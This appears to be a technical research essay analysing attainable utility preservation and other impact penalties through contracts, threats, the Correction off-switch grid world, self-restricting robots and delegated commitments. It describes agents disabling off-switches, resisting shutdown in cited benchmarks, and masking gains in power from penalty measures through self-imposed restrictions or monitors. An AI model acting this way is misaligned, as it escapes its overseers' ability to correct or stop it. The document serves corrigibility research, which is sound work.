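The agent can break the promise without penalty, however, because doing nothing never incurs one under the stepwise baseline. If the penalty has a weight of 0.6, delivering at once reduces the agent's reward by 0.39. An agent that stands to gain less than that from delivering, including the return of its deposit, will let the deadline pass. It could also sell the goods to someone else straight after lodging the deposit. Its rollout value would then fall from 0.34 to 0, so the penalty before weighting would be 0.34, about half the penalty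 for delivering. The penalty is this small because the baseline already includes most of the loss from breaking the promise.

Turner's group use a single-step comparison, which makes the penalty all or nothing. Lodging the deposit would incur no penalty if they looked three steps ahead, but the full penalty of 1 if they looked six steps ahead. A counterparty could therefore remove the penalty for lodging a deposit by setting a deadline after the step at which the comparison takes place.

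What happens if the agent does nothing matters more than how firmly it is bound. Under *ERC-8183*, a client can reclaim its money if the work never arrives, so funding a job has no penalty if the provider also does nothing in the simulation, apart from any discount for the wait. The bond in Bindschaedler's system pays out only after an action has caused damage. An idle agent would never forfeit it, so posting it has no penalty either. A performance bond can't work like this, because it backs a promise to deliver, and doing nothing breaks that promise.

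### The winding road

Krakovna and colleagues found a similar fault in an example about driving. On a winding road, doing nothing at almost any moment leads to a crash. They noted that a driving agent would therefore get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since a crash would have spilled it anyway. Krakovna described the opposite error in the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a forum post about delegation to a second agent. Inaction rollouts can penalize the driver repeatedly for turning the wheel to stay on the road, which Krakovna called "a general issue with inaction rollouts that needs to be fixed".

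The deposit produces both errors. Delivering the goods is like steering, and selling them to someone else is like spilling the coffee. A promise that needs constant upkeep is even more like driving. Suppose each delivery only resets the deadline to five steps away. An agent that delivers at every step then incurs an AUP penalty of $0.9^4 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.07$ each time. After fifteen deliveries the total is about 1, the same as the penalty for losing the whole deposit at once.

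The original inaction baseline, in which the agent never acts at all, handles the deposit better. With no rollout, the penalty is 0 while the agent can still recover its money and after it delivers, and 1 for every step after it defaults. This gives the agent a reason to keep a commitment without discouraging it from making one. But this baseline brings back offsetting. If some of the auxiliary rewards depend on who has the goods, an agent that has delivered them and recovered its deposit would benefit from taking them back.

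### A threat that works has no penalty

An agent could also sign a contract to cut off a supplier permanently if the supplier raises its price, with the company's payment system enforcing the clause automatically. The supplier will review its price in five steps, and one auxiliary reward is worth 1 as long as the agent can buy from the supplier. If the supplier were certain to raise its price, the clause would take effect in the rollout and signing would have a penalty of 0.59, the same as for the deposit. If the threat works, the supplier doesn't raise its price, so the clause never takes effect and the penalty is 0.

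With a 1% chance that the supplier raises its price anyway, the penalty is $0.01 \times 0.9^5 \approx 0.006$. That is a hundredth of the penalty for the deposit, although the agent stands to lose the same amount on the same date. If there is a 1% chance at every step instead of a single review, the penalty is

$$1 - \frac{1-0.9}{1-0.9 \times 0.99} \approx 0.08$$

which is still only a seventh of the penalty for a promise that the agent was always going to keep.

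These figures have some justification, since a 1% chance of a loss is much less serious than a certain loss, and people price insurance in the same way. But the deposit was never at much risk either, and the figures miss this because the rollout accounts for the supplier's likely behaviour but not the agent's own.

The agent also has to get the 1% from its model of the supplier, and that model has to allow for mistakes. The forum post *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* warns that automatic deterrents can respond to events their designers did not foresee, and notes that weather anomalies have nearly led to mistaken nuclear launches. A payment system that mistook a change in exchange rates for a price rise would likewise cut off the supplier. The agent would incur no further penalty at that point, because it did nothing, and the supplier's own losses would not count either.

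A bigger threat can even have a smaller penalty. Suppose the agent threatens to stop buying from all ten companies in the supplier's group, each with its own auxiliary reward, and this reduces the chance of a price rise from 1% to 0.05%. The potential loss is ten times as large, but the expected loss is halved, and so is the penalty.

AUP may also detect a successful threat through the money it saves. If the supplier would otherwise have raised its price, the threat leaves the agent with more money than doing nothing would have, and AUP penalizes that gain. A decrease-only penalty, which did better in the deposit case, does not.

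If the agent has to carry out the threat itself instead, making the threat has no penalty, because an idle agent never carries it out in the rollout. Cutting off the supplier later has a penalty of 1. A supplier that knew this might well doubt the threat. The agent can make the threat credible, and avoid nearly all of the penalty, by having an automatic system carry it out. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that simple automatic mechanisms suit destructive threats but may be unable to represent complex trade contracts. Inaction rollouts would thus give threats a further advantage in the area where they are already easiest to make.

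### A baseline in which the agent keeps its promises

For the winding road, Krakovna's group suggest a baseline in which the car follows the road, but add that such a baseline is hard to define without reference to the task. Contracts make this easier because they state what the agent has to do. In the travel example, the goal is already written in a formal language that a program can check. A designer could therefore replace "do nothing" with "do nothing except perform existing contracts" in both the baseline and the rollouts.

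| Penalty | Lodging the deposit | Delivering at the next step | Letting the deadline pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, agent idle in rollouts | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Decrease-only, agent idle in rollouts | 0.59 | 0 | 0 |
| Either, agent performs its contracts | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The penalty of 1 for missing the deadline is again 0.59 when discounted back to the moment the agent lodges the deposit. The change moves the penalty from making the promise to breaking it. If the agent had only an 80% chance of delivering, lodging the deposit would have a penalty of 0.12, which seems reasonable. The purchasing agent would still be penalized for signing its contract, because taking the custom part rules out the alternatives.

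Lindner's group proposed simulating the agent's actual policy, which would also give a penalty of 0 for an agent that is going to deliver. However, the penalty would then depend on the agent's policy, which itself depends on the penalty.

A baseline in which the agent performs its contracts has a drawback for the principal. Doing nothing can now incur a penalty, so if the company told the agent to abandon a promise, the agent would be penalized for obeying. This baseline also lowers the penalty for threats. Suppose the contract obliges the agent to cut off the supplier itself. With an idle baseline, the agent would incur a penalty of 1 for doing so. With the new baseline, it incurs a penalty of 0.006 for signing and none for carrying out the threat, because the baseline agent would carry it out too.

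One response is to include only contracts the principal has approved. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends explicit approval before an agent commits to irreversible or high-value transactions, along with cancellation periods in which people can contest a bad agreement. Approval would let a person reject the threat before it took effect. But the agent would need that person's approval for every deposit it wanted to make, or it would incur the old penalty for any deposit nobody had reviewed.

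### Varying what others do

Changing the agent's baseline does not help predict how the supplier will react. In the published grid worlds, other people behave as simply as the sushi diner, and Krakovna's group was also able to use a perfect model of the environment to work out what happens after a no-op. A supplier that reacts to a threat is much harder to simulate.

A cautious designer could run the rollouts with several versions of the supplier and count only the worst result. If one version raises its price, the penalty for the threat is 0.59, however unlikely the agent thinks a price rise is. But almost any agreement looks bad in the worst case. A customer might wrongly reject the goods and keep the deposit, which would bring the penalty for lodging it back to 0.59 even if the agent performs its contracts in the rollout. A pledge to a crowdfunding project with little hope of reaching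 its target would have the same penalty as paying the money.

A milder version would set a minimum probability for any event that triggers a clause and that someone else controls. With a minimum of 20%, the penalty is 0.12 for the threat against the supplier and 1.18 for the threat against all ten companies, so the agent no longer gains by escalating. The minimum doesn't affect the deposit, because the agent itself controls whether it delivers.

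Ordinary supply contracts would be penalized, though. Many let the buyer leave if the supplier goes bankrupt, fails a safety inspection or breaks the law. With ten such clauses, each with an independent 20% chance of ending the relationship at the fifth step, the penalty is $(1-0.8^{10}) \times 0.9^5 \approx 0.53$, almost as much as for the deposit under the original rollouts. To avoid this, someone would have to mark which clauses are threats and which are routine protection. The formulas can't make that distinction, because losing a supplier over a price rise reduces the agent's options as much as losing one over a failed inspection.

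## A robot that disables its off-switch

A supplier that trusts an agent's promise may still doubt the company behind it, which can switch the agent off before it delivers. An agent that could rule this out would be more credible, but its principal would lose the power to override it. The clearest test of impact penalties against that kind of loss is an experiment by Turner and colleagues, in which a simulated robot can finish its task only by disabling its own off-switch. (A robot built to maximise human power may also block a button that would destroy it, though for different reasons.)

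### The Correction level

The experiment uses a small grid world called Correction. Turner, who posts on the forum LessWrong as TurnTrout, introduced it in 2018 as "Survival Incentive". It has about 19 states, according to the later forum post *Attainable Utility Preservation*. At each step, the robot moves one square or stays where it is. It earns 1 point for reaching a goal square, and it disables the off-switch by touching it. If it hasn't disabled the switch within two steps, it shuts down and the episode ends. A yellow light comes on one step before shutdown and turns red at shutdown. The robot can't reach the goal in two steps, so it has to disable the switch to get there.

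The designers want the robot to accept shutdown, but its reward doesn't reflect this. Turner's group kept a second score, hidden from the robot, which subtracts 2 points for disabling the switch. A robot that disables the switch and reaches the goal scores $1 - 2 = -1$. A robot that does nothing scores 0, the best possible result.

Each of the 30 random auxiliary rewards gave every state a value between 0 and 1. The robot learned by trial and error how much of each reward it could collect, over 6,000 episodes. It moved entirely at random in the first 4,000 and made a random move one time in five after that. The discount factor was 0.996, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ was 0.67, except for the RR agent, which used 0.2. Most of the agents then planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid world. The exceptions were a standard agent with no penalty and "model-free" AUP, which can't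 simulate what happens later.

| Agent | Baseline | Changes counted | Left the switch alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Stepwise inaction | Gains and losses | Yes |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Inaction | Gains and losses | Yes |
| AUP, decrease-only | Stepwise inaction | Losses | No |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Starting state | Gains and losses | No |
| AUP, model-free | Stepwise inaction, one step ahead | Gains and losses | No |
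| RR | Inaction | Losses | No |
| Standard | None | None | No |

The second agent in the table failed a different level by offsetting, so only full AUP passed all five test levels.

### Why the penalty has to count gains

If the robot does nothing, it shuts down and can collect no more auxiliary reward. If it disables the switch, it can keep collecting, so every auxiliary total is higher than if it had done nothing. A decrease-only penalty doesn't count these gains, and RR doesn't count the states that stay reachable because the robot is still on, so neither penalizes the robot for escaping shutdown.

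Yet escaping shutdown defeats the purpose of AUP, which is to keep later correction possible. An agent loses ability if it breaks something the corrected task needs, but it gains ability if it gets out of its designers' reach, for example by hiding in the factory where it works. Only a penalty that counts gains in ability discourages the agent from escaping.

An absolute penalty also gives the agent no reason to switch itself off. TurnTrout illustrated this with an agent that expects a person to shut it down with 95% probability. The agent has three auxiliary goals, each worth 1 for standing on a particular square. Disabling the switch raises its expected ability to achieve them by 0.95, and shutting itself down lowers it by 0.05. The 2018 version of AUP divides these changes by the impact of a small reference action, here 0.5, giving penalties of 1.9 and 0.1. The agent never takes an action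 with a penalty above 1, so it does not disable the switch.

Krakovna and colleagues ran the Correction level with their own agents. With the inaction baseline, the decrease-only versions of RR and AUP disabled the switch and the absolute versions did not. The outcome here therefore depends on whether the penalty counts gains, and RR fails only because its standard form does not. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, likewise concludes that RR would pass all five levels with an absolute penalty and the stepwise baseline.

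The two groups got different results with the starting-state baseline. In the run by Krakovna's group, the agent left the switch alone under every penalty with this baseline, and the group suggests this is probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. Tuning may also explain part of the difference. Krakovna's group chose the weight that gave each penalty its best hidden score, while Turner's group used 0.67 and found that their starting-state agent left the switch alone only at weights above 1.

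Krakovna and colleagues also looked at another grid world, in which an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. The difference between decrease-only and absolute penalties did not hold there, so the result from Correction depends on how the simulation represents switching an agent off.

### Looking one step ahead is not enough

Model-free AUP counts gains and still disables the switch. Turner and colleagues explain why with a single auxiliary reward, worth 1 for every step that the robot is on. If the robot disables the switch now, it can collect

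$$\frac{1}{1-0.996} = 250$$

If it does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next. They put its total in that case at $0.996/(1-0.996) = 249$, so the penalty for disabling the switch at once is only 1. Compared with actually shutting down, which is worth 0, the penalty would be 250. (If the step spent waiting also earns the reward, the first penalty is 0 instead of 1, which makes no practical difference.)

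Even before it touches the switch, the robot counts as able to stay on, just as the custom part counted as available before the purchasing agent signed.

The scale term is 249, so the scaled penalty is about 0.004 when the comparison is one step ahead and about 1 when it is with shutdown. With a weight of $\lambda = 0.67$, these become 0.003 and 0.67. The net reward for reaching the goal is $1-\lambda = 0.33$, so subtracting a further 0.67 makes the trip to the goal unattractive, but subtracting a further 0.003 doesn't. Raising the weight helps the model-free agent only above 1, where that net reward is negative.

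Inaction rollouts solve the problem in this level. The planning agents compare disabling the switch and then waiting until step nine with waiting the whole time. By step nine, the idle robot has shut down and its totals are zero. *Attainable Utility Preservation* describes a shorter comparison that also works, ending after five steps. But the rollout has to last longer than the countdown. If shutdown came at step twelve, the idle robot would still be on at step nine and might still have time to disable the switch, so the penalty could again be close to zero. The penalty missed the forfeited deposit in the same way when the deadline was distant.

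### Supervisor or obstacle

Counting gains also has a drawback. A commenter on the 2018 post by TurnTrout pointed out that the switch in the grid world could be a supervisor's signal, which the robot should respect, or an obstacle, which it should remove. An absolute penalty discourages disabling the switch equally in either case, and the robot can't determine from the level which case it is in. Likewise, an agent would be protecting its plans from interruption whether it arranged a contract so that a thief with a stolen password couldn't cancel it or so that the company couldn't.

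Language-model agents face a similar problem. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with 32 shutdown requests, planted in files and query results, that they should have ignored. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of them. Qwen 3.8 27B obeyed none, but it also failed to stop for 47.5% of genuine requests on the same benchmark. That figure fell to 11.7% when the agents could check the sender's signature. The signature gave them information about where the interruption came from, which the commenter had found missing from the grid world.

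### What larger tests have followed

Turner's group conclude from the Correction level that AUP agents are significantly easier to correct. Their evidence is a single switch in this one tiny level, and the agents they tested store a separate value for every state and have an obvious way to do nothing. The two agents that passed also had a perfect model of what would happen next.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced much larger game worlds for studying side effects, and noted that RR and AUP needed further research before anyone could apply them at that scale. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested AUP in these worlds, which have billions of states instead of dozens. Cells in them live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent had to create or remove some cells, while its reward ignored damage to others. AUP needed only a single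 auxiliary reward, which a neural network learned from random exploration. In a task where new cells appeared at random, AUP earned 111% of the reward that the same learning algorithm earned without a penalty, and caused 39% as many side effects. In another task, it removed only about a quarter of the side effects.

This shows that the method can work outside toy grids, but the tests had no off-switch. The agents also compared their options only one step ahead, without rollouts, and the version of AUP that does this disables the switch in Correction.

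More recent shutdown tests cover far more situations, but they evaluate existing models rather than training them under an impact penalty. In 63,000 trials with seven models, Biyani and colleagues found that agents failed to stop between 0.8% and 3.6% of the time, depending on the type of task. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents decisions about their own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. Across 15 models, the agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome in 26.4% of episodes. The problem in Correction is therefore still current, but the evidence that an impact penalty helps with it comes from very simple agents. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the absolute form of AUP in its method for newer agents.

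### An override that nobody plans to use

In Correction, the robot will certainly be shut down unless it prevents this, and shutdown ends all auxiliary reward. Most overrides are less drastic. Let $p$ be the chance that the principal would use an override, and $f$ the share of the agent's auxiliary totals that it would eliminate. If the rollouts run past the point where the override would be used, removing it raises the totals by a share $pf$ of their full value, so the scaled penalty is roughly $pf$, compared with 1 in Correction.

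In one case in the 2018 post, the agent thinks a person is only 0.1% likely to shut it down (a small $p$), and the penalty for disabling the switch falls from 1.9 to 0.002. The penalty goes back up to about 1.9 when the agent sees the person getting ready to use the switch. This agent did nothing because it had nothing to gain from disabling the switch, but one that did could disable it almost without penalty before anyone thought of using it.

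Commitments usually come at such a moment. When an agent signs away the company's right to cancel a contract, the company probably has no plan to cancel. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the company would cancel, and that cancellation would remove 2% of the agent's auxiliary totals. The penalty for giving up the right is then about 0.001, even if a mistake in the contract could ruin the company.

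### Obligations that outlive shutdown

Some contracts increase the agent's chances of staying on. For example, a clause that makes the company pay a large fee for switching the agent off might lower the chance of shutdown from 50% to 10%. The agent's expected auxiliary totals would then rise from 50% to 90% of their full value. An absolute penalty would count this gain as 40% of the full value, although nobody has touched the switch.

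A contract that only outlasts the agent is different, because it leaves the off-switch working. Suppose, in another invented example, that an agent manages a company's move to new premises. On its last day, it signs a five-year lease that the company can't cancel. The company switches the agent off that evening as planned, but still owes five years' rent.

The lease doesn't help the agent avoid shutdown, so an absolute penalty has no gain to count, and there may be no loss either. For example, an auxiliary reward might be worth 1 for each day the company owes no rent. In the published experiments, all auxiliary totals are zero once an episode ends. If the same rule applies here, the agent's total is zero from that evening on, whether or not it signed.

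A designer could instead keep counting the reward after shutdown. With a discount of 0.996 per day and a rollout that runs past the evening, the unscaled penalties are as follows.

| How the designer counts rent-free days | Disabling the switch | Signing the lease |
|---|---|---|
| Only while the agent is on | 250 | 0 |
| After shutdown as well | 0 | about 250 |

If the penalty counts auxiliary reward past shutdown, it detects the lease but misses the disabled switch, because the company stays free of rent whether the agent is on or off. In Correction, the penalty detects the disabled switch because auxiliary reward ends when the agent is shut down, and the same rule makes it miss the lease.

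The designer could include both kinds of reward, but the second requires more foresight. Random rewards were enough in Correction because shutdown affects all of them at once. A lease affects only rewards that depend on the company's obligations, so the designer has to include those obligations in the world model and keep tracking them after the agent is gone. A note added to *Attainable Utility Preservation* in 2021 predicts this kind of difficulty. According to the note, AUP will solve much of the side-effect problem for agents below human level that have a single principal and handle nearby objects. Effects far from the agent look harder because they need not change what the agent itself can achieve.

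The 2018 version of AUP had a safeguard that would stop the agent from signing the lease. If the agent is certain to shut down whatever it does, the reference action has no measurable impact either. Every action except doing nothing then has a penalty of 1.01, which is over the limit. The safeguard therefore also blocks anything else useful the agent might do on its last day.

The company could also insist on a clause that ends the lease if it switches the agent off. Shutdown would then cancel the obligation too, as it does for the robot in the grid world. But the company could cancel whenever it liked without paying, so the landlord would have little reason to turn other tenants away.

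## A robot that restricts its own actions to lower its penalty

An impact penalty can also give an agent a reason to bind itself when there is no other party to reassure. In July 2020, Stuart Armstrong, who has written a series of forum posts on ways around impact penalties, described a robot that earns a reward for reaching a blue button. The robot can reduce its penalty by first making itself unable to move south, a direction it never meant to take. In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020), he then looked for the cause of this behavior. An agent is time-inconsistent if it wants something different from what its later self will want, which can give it a reason to restrict that later self.

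### The blue button and the red button

The robot can move one square in any of four directions or do nothing. It earns a reward of $r$ the first time it stands on the blue button. The penalty is AUP with a single auxiliary reward, worth $p$ the first time the robot stands on a red button. If the red button is $n$ steps away, the robot's auxiliary total is $p\gamma^n$, so moving from $n$ to $m$ steps away carries a penalty of $p\,|\gamma^n - \gamma^m|$. Armstrong leaves out AUP's scale term and discounts the reward but not the penalties.

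At the start, the red button is seven steps away. The direct route to the blue button takes eight steps and passes three squares north of the red one, so the robot's distance from the red button falls from seven to three and then rises to seven again. The penalties within each half telescope, and the total for the short route is

$$r\gamma^8 - 2p\,(\gamma^3 - \gamma^7)$$

A second route takes 46 steps and leads the robot up to 30 steps away from the red button before it comes back to within seven:

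$$r\gamma^{46} - 2p\,(\gamma^7 - \gamma^{30})$$

The third option is to start with a free action that blocks the robot from moving south for the next $n$ turns, where $n$ is more than 30. The fastest way to the red button is now to walk to the squares north of it, wait for the block to end and take three steps south, which takes $n+3$ turns. Blocking itself therefore incurs a single penalty of $p(\gamma^7 - \gamma^{n+3})$. After that the robot can walk straight to the blue button without further penalty, because at every step the red button is equally many turns away whether the robot moves or waits. The total is

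$$r\gamma^8 - p\,(\gamma^7 - \gamma^{n+3})$$

With $r = 3$, $p = 1$, $\gamma = 0.8$ and a block of 31 turns, the options compare as follows.

| What the robot does | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays where it is | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the short route | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Takes the long route | 0.00 | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| Blocks itself, then takes the short route | 0.50 | 0.21 | +0.29 |

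The robot does best by staying where it is unless it can block itself, in which case it crosses exactly the squares that weren't worth crossing before. It would give up as much as 0.29 of its reward for the block, so anyone who could sell it one could profit without giving anything up. Even if blocking itself took a turn, the total would still be about +0.19.

The incentive depends heavily on the discount factor. At 0.996, the default in the AUP experiments, a 31-turn block has a penalty of about 0.10, compared with 0.03 for the short route, so the robot would have no incentive to block itself for that long. It would still have an incentive to use a six-turn block, which ends when the robot is two squares past the point nearest the red button and reduces the total penalty from 0.031 to 0.020. Turner and colleagues found that low discount factors penalize movement itself, because the auxiliary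 totals then depend mostly on the robot's immediate surroundings. Long blocks are also attractive at low discount factors.

The result doesn't depend on simplifying the penalty. If we put the scale term back and discount the penalties at 0.8, a 12-turn block, long enough to cover the whole walk, has a penalty of 0.83, compared with 0.98 for the short route without a block.

### Other baselines

The starting-state baseline and the inaction baseline are the same here, since only the robot moves. In both, the robot's counterpart stays seven steps from the red button. At each step the penalty is $p\,|\gamma^7 - \gamma^n|$, where $n$ is the actual number of turns the robot would need. With the same numbers as before, the short route now has a total penalty of 1.04.

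Under these baselines, the robot benefits from keeping the red button exactly seven turns away. At every step, it could renew a self-imposed ban on moving south for the next four turns, which would keep the button at that distance throughout the walk and make the penalty zero. Armstrong's earlier post, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, states the general problem. Since the penalty depends on what the agent could do later, the agent can evade it by restricting its later actions through its body, its programming or its circumstances. A limit on what the agent is able to do then becomes a limit only on what it actually does.

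Under these two baselines, a decrease-only penalty removes the robot's incentive to restrict itself. Restricting itself can only reduce what the robot could achieve and doesn't change the baseline total, so it can increase the measured loss but can't reduce it. Krakovna and colleagues' future-tasks bonus has the same property, because the robot gets no extra credit for being closer to a goal than the idle reference agent is. On the short route, the robot is never more than seven steps from the red button, so a decrease-only penalty for losing access to it would be zero anyway.

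But decrease-only penalties also failed to stop the robot in Correction from disabling its off-switch. A designer who protects the switch by also penalizing gains in ability therefore gives the agent a reason to restrict itself to cancel out those gains. With the stepwise baseline, even a decrease-only penalty may not help, since the block lowers both of the totals that the penalty compares. In the example, the decrease-only penalty is 0.30 for the short route and 0.21 for the 31-turn block.

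### Where the inconsistency comes from

People also bind their later selves, but usually to stop them from doing something they would otherwise do. Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he expected to steer towards the sirens. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) describes an AI that weighs future rewards differently as time passes and might constrain its future self to keep it to the present plan. Armstrong's robot has no such conflict with its later self, which has no reason to press the red button, so the block changes only what the robot is able to do.

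The robot's block is an odd kind of commitment because nobody responds to it. It changes only the calculation of the robot's penalty. The purchasing agent, by contrast, signed a contract because the supplier would act differently once the agent was bound.

Armstrong considered two explanations. One was that the stepwise baseline changes at every step. The other was that the penalty includes a maximum over the agent's own possible policies, as AUP's $Q_i$ does. To separate them, Armstrong writes the penalty as a function

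$$f(\mu, A, s_t, s'_t)$$

where $\mu$ is the environment, $A$ is the set of actions available to the agent, $s_t$ is the actual state and $s'_t$ the baseline state. Suppose first that $f$ does not depend on $A$. With a starting-state or inaction baseline, $s'_t$ is the same whatever the agent has done, so the penalty is an ordinary reward that depends on the current state. With the stepwise baseline it depends on the previous state as well, which is also common for rewards. Either way, the agent gains nothing by shrinking $A$. The incentive appears only when $f$ depends on $A$, so the maximum is to blame and not the resetting of the baseline.

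A measure that scored the world regardless of what the agent could do would therefore avoid this form of the problem. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, for example, allows arbitrary scoring functions in place of AUP's $Q$-values.

### An action the robot lacks, or a state it is in

Armstrong then raises a difficulty with this diagnosis. "The robot can't go south" might mean that south is missing from its set of actions, $A$. It might also mean that the robot is in a new state, identical to the old one except that choosing south has the same effect as doing nothing. The robot behaves the same way under both descriptions, but under the second, $A$ never changes, so the robot counts as time-consistent. It merely prefers to be in a state where choosing south does nothing, and doesn't want to restrict its future self's actions.

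Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made a similar point in reply to the example. AUP defines an ordinary reward function, and agents with such rewards are normally time-consistent. The robot is an exception because the block is outside the modelled environment but still affects the penalty. If the model included the block, it would need a variable recording whether the robot's actions are restricted. The penalty would then depend on that variable, which Shah says we intuitively don't want. Modelling the restriction this way makes the robot formally consistent but doesn't change what it does.

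Moving restrictions into the state is not unusual. *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* (Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) does it for problems such as online advertising, where some adverts are unavailable because a campaign has run out of budget. Recording the available actions as part of the state turns the problem into a standard Markov decision process, but can multiply the number of states by $2^k$ for $k$ actions, or by 32 for the robot's five. In those problems, outside events determine which actions are available, whereas an agent that chooses its own restrictions can choose the ones that reduce its penalty.

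### It depends on who calculates the penalty

Whether the robot benefits also depends on how it calculates its auxiliary totals. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) study agents whose chosen actions may change before they take effect, for instance because a supervisor overrides them or a motor is damaged. They prove that an agent whose values solve the standard optimality equations, as Q-learning's do, behaves as if its chosen actions always took effect. Turner's group used Q-learning for their auxiliary totals. If the robot's block changed its chosen actions before they reached its wheels, and no state recorded the block, the learned totals would be the same as if the red button were still seven steps away. Blocking its own actions would then neither incur nor avoid a penalty.

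This removes the robot's incentive, but it also means AUP would miss real losses. Langlois and Everitt note that such agents don't detect or avoid damage to themselves. A company's agent that irrevocably gave up its access to the company's bank account could likewise keep its old auxiliary totals and receive no penalty. The result also does not extend to agents that account for the filter when they plan, or to methods that search directly for the policy that earns the most reward, both of which can learn to exploit the block.

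A commenter on *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* suggested having something outside the agent calculate the penalty as though the agent were unrestricted. If this outside scorer took restrictions into account, the agent would need a way to report them, and might use the same channel to make promises. It could promise always to follow the lowest-penalty policy that still achieves its goal. If the scorer accepted this promise, it would leave every high-penalty action out of its calculations, and the agent would avoid the penalty. The scorer would then be a kind of counterparty, and a more credible promise would reduce the penalty more.

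An outside scorer could also penalise the robot for the block and then ignore the block when scoring later steps. The robot would incur 0.21 for blocking itself and 0.60 for the walk, so its total would be −0.31 and it would stay where it was. But the scorer has to recognise self-restrictions. If the robot locks a gate on the way south and throws away the key, that could count as a restriction on its actions or as a change to the world. If the scorer treats it as a change to the world, the robot gets the same reduction in its penalty as before.

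### Options that nobody wants

In reply to the example, Turner agreed that other baselines could also make an agent willing to give something up to restrict its later abilities, but said this is sometimes desirable. If a task makes an agent more capable, it may be better for the agent to become more capable in one narrow respect than in general.

Suppose an agent needs administrator access to install an update, and this access would also let it delete the company's files. An absolute penalty counts the access as a gain in ability. The agent can reduce the penalty by giving up its permission to delete files before it logs in. A company that never wants the agent to delete anything loses nothing by this and is better protected against mistakes. Armstrong's block has the same advantage if the red button does something nobody would ever want. With the block, the robot can do a job it would otherwise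 have refused, and it can't press the button by accident.

### Options the principal may want later

Now suppose that at step four, when the robot is three squares from the red button, the company cancels its original order and tells the robot to press that button. An unrestricted robot gets there in three steps. One that began with a 31-turn block still has 27 turns to wait, so it needs 30. With a discount factor of 0.8, the value of carrying out the new order falls from 0.51 to about 0.001.

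Apart from the penalty, the company gains nothing from the robot walking to the blue button with the block rather than without it, since the robot arrives at the same time either way. Turner's group wanted agents to preserve their ability to pursue a corrected goal, but here their penalty makes the robot slower to respond to a correction.

AUP can't distinguish this red button from the one that nobody wants pressed, because the auxiliary reward is the same in both cases. A designer who knew the company might use the red button could give that goal more weight, but this would raise the penalty for both the block and walking past the button, and the robot would still prefer the block to an unrestricted walk.

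The penalty also does little to keep a restriction short when the discount factor is low. With the numbers from the table, a permanent block has a penalty of 0.2097, while a 31-turn block has one of 0.2092. If the permanent block were slightly easier to arrange, the robot would choose it and never be able to go south again. With a discount factor of 0.996, a permanent block would have a penalty of about 0.97, so the robot would have a strong reason to prefer a brief one.

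Current language models are unreliable at working out for themselves which options they will need. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, tested them on short puzzles in which an agent can read records and then travel back in time to change something. Under one rule, whatever the agent has read becomes fixed, so reading the wrong record can rule out the change it needs. In the 30 puzzles where the best policy was to leave a particular record unread, Claude Sonnet 5.5 read it in 56% of runs, GPT-6 Luna in 39% and DeepSeek Flash in 4%. Sonnet succeeded in 67% of runs, compared with 91% for the best policy. Adding a note under every record, warning that reading it could make some changes impossible, reduced Sonnet's rate of reading the record it should have left unread to 1% and Luna's to 6%.

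These agents had no impact penalty, and the options they lost mattered to their own task. An option that matters only if someone later changes the task is probably even easier to overlook.

### A restriction that hides a gain

Self-binding can do more damage when the agent uses it to hide an increase in power. Turner has described an agent that builds a machine to monitor it. If the agent starts to pursue the auxiliary goal, the machine limits it to what it could have achieved before. The agent's ability to achieve the auxiliary goal therefore never rises, and it can become much more powerful in pursuing its main goal without a penalty.

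In Correction, for example, the robot could disable its off-switch and attach a device that shuts it down unless it heads straight for the goal. After nine idle steps, the planning version of AUP would register the robot as shut down whether or not it had disabled the switch, so it would measure almost no gain. The device would block only behaviour the robot had no use for, but its designers could no longer stop it. They would need a safeguard that doesn't depend on the auxiliary totals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks access to the off-switch above both low impact and task reward, so a smaller impact penalty can't compensate for disabling the switch.

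### Letting the principal lift the restriction

Where the robot's restriction is useful, the company could keep the power to remove it. The robot would block itself from moving south, and only the company could lift the block, but not at the robot's request. The robot can't plan on having the block lifted, so its auxiliary total stays low and it still gets the smaller penalty. If the company wants the red button pressed at step four, it lifts the block and the robot arrives three steps later.

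This arrangement works because AUP measures what the robot can do, not what the company can do through it. It suits temporary restrictions, such as the one on deleting files. It would not satisfy a counterparty that needed the robot to stay away from the red button, because the company could send the robot there at any time.

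## A commitment carried out by a second agent

If a supplier needs a promise that neither an AI nor its company can take back, the AI can have a second agent with fixed instructions carry it out. This is more credible than a promise alone, because the supplier can read the instructions instead of guessing what the AI or the company will want later.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, illustrates this with a house that is worth $20,000 to its buyer. Suppose the buyer acts for a board of directors that has authorised $16,000 and can't meet again for several months. A seller who knows this must choose between $16,000 and no sale. Schelling adds that a third party who holds someone to a commitment must be hard to reach, or the other side could pay that person to relax the terms.

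A commitment made through a delegate may work even if the other side can't see the delegate's instructions. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, start from Katz's 1991 result that a delegate with a hidden contract doesn't change a game's Nash equilibria, the outcomes in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. They then consider a game in which one player must offer another either $1 or $5 out of $6, and both get nothing if the offer is refused. Someone who plays alone accepts $1. But if the proposer sees that the other player has paid for a delegate, the proposer may conclude that nobody would pay for a delegate who accepts $1, and may therefore offer $5. The argument assumes that the player can't renegotiate the delegate's contract once the game has begun.

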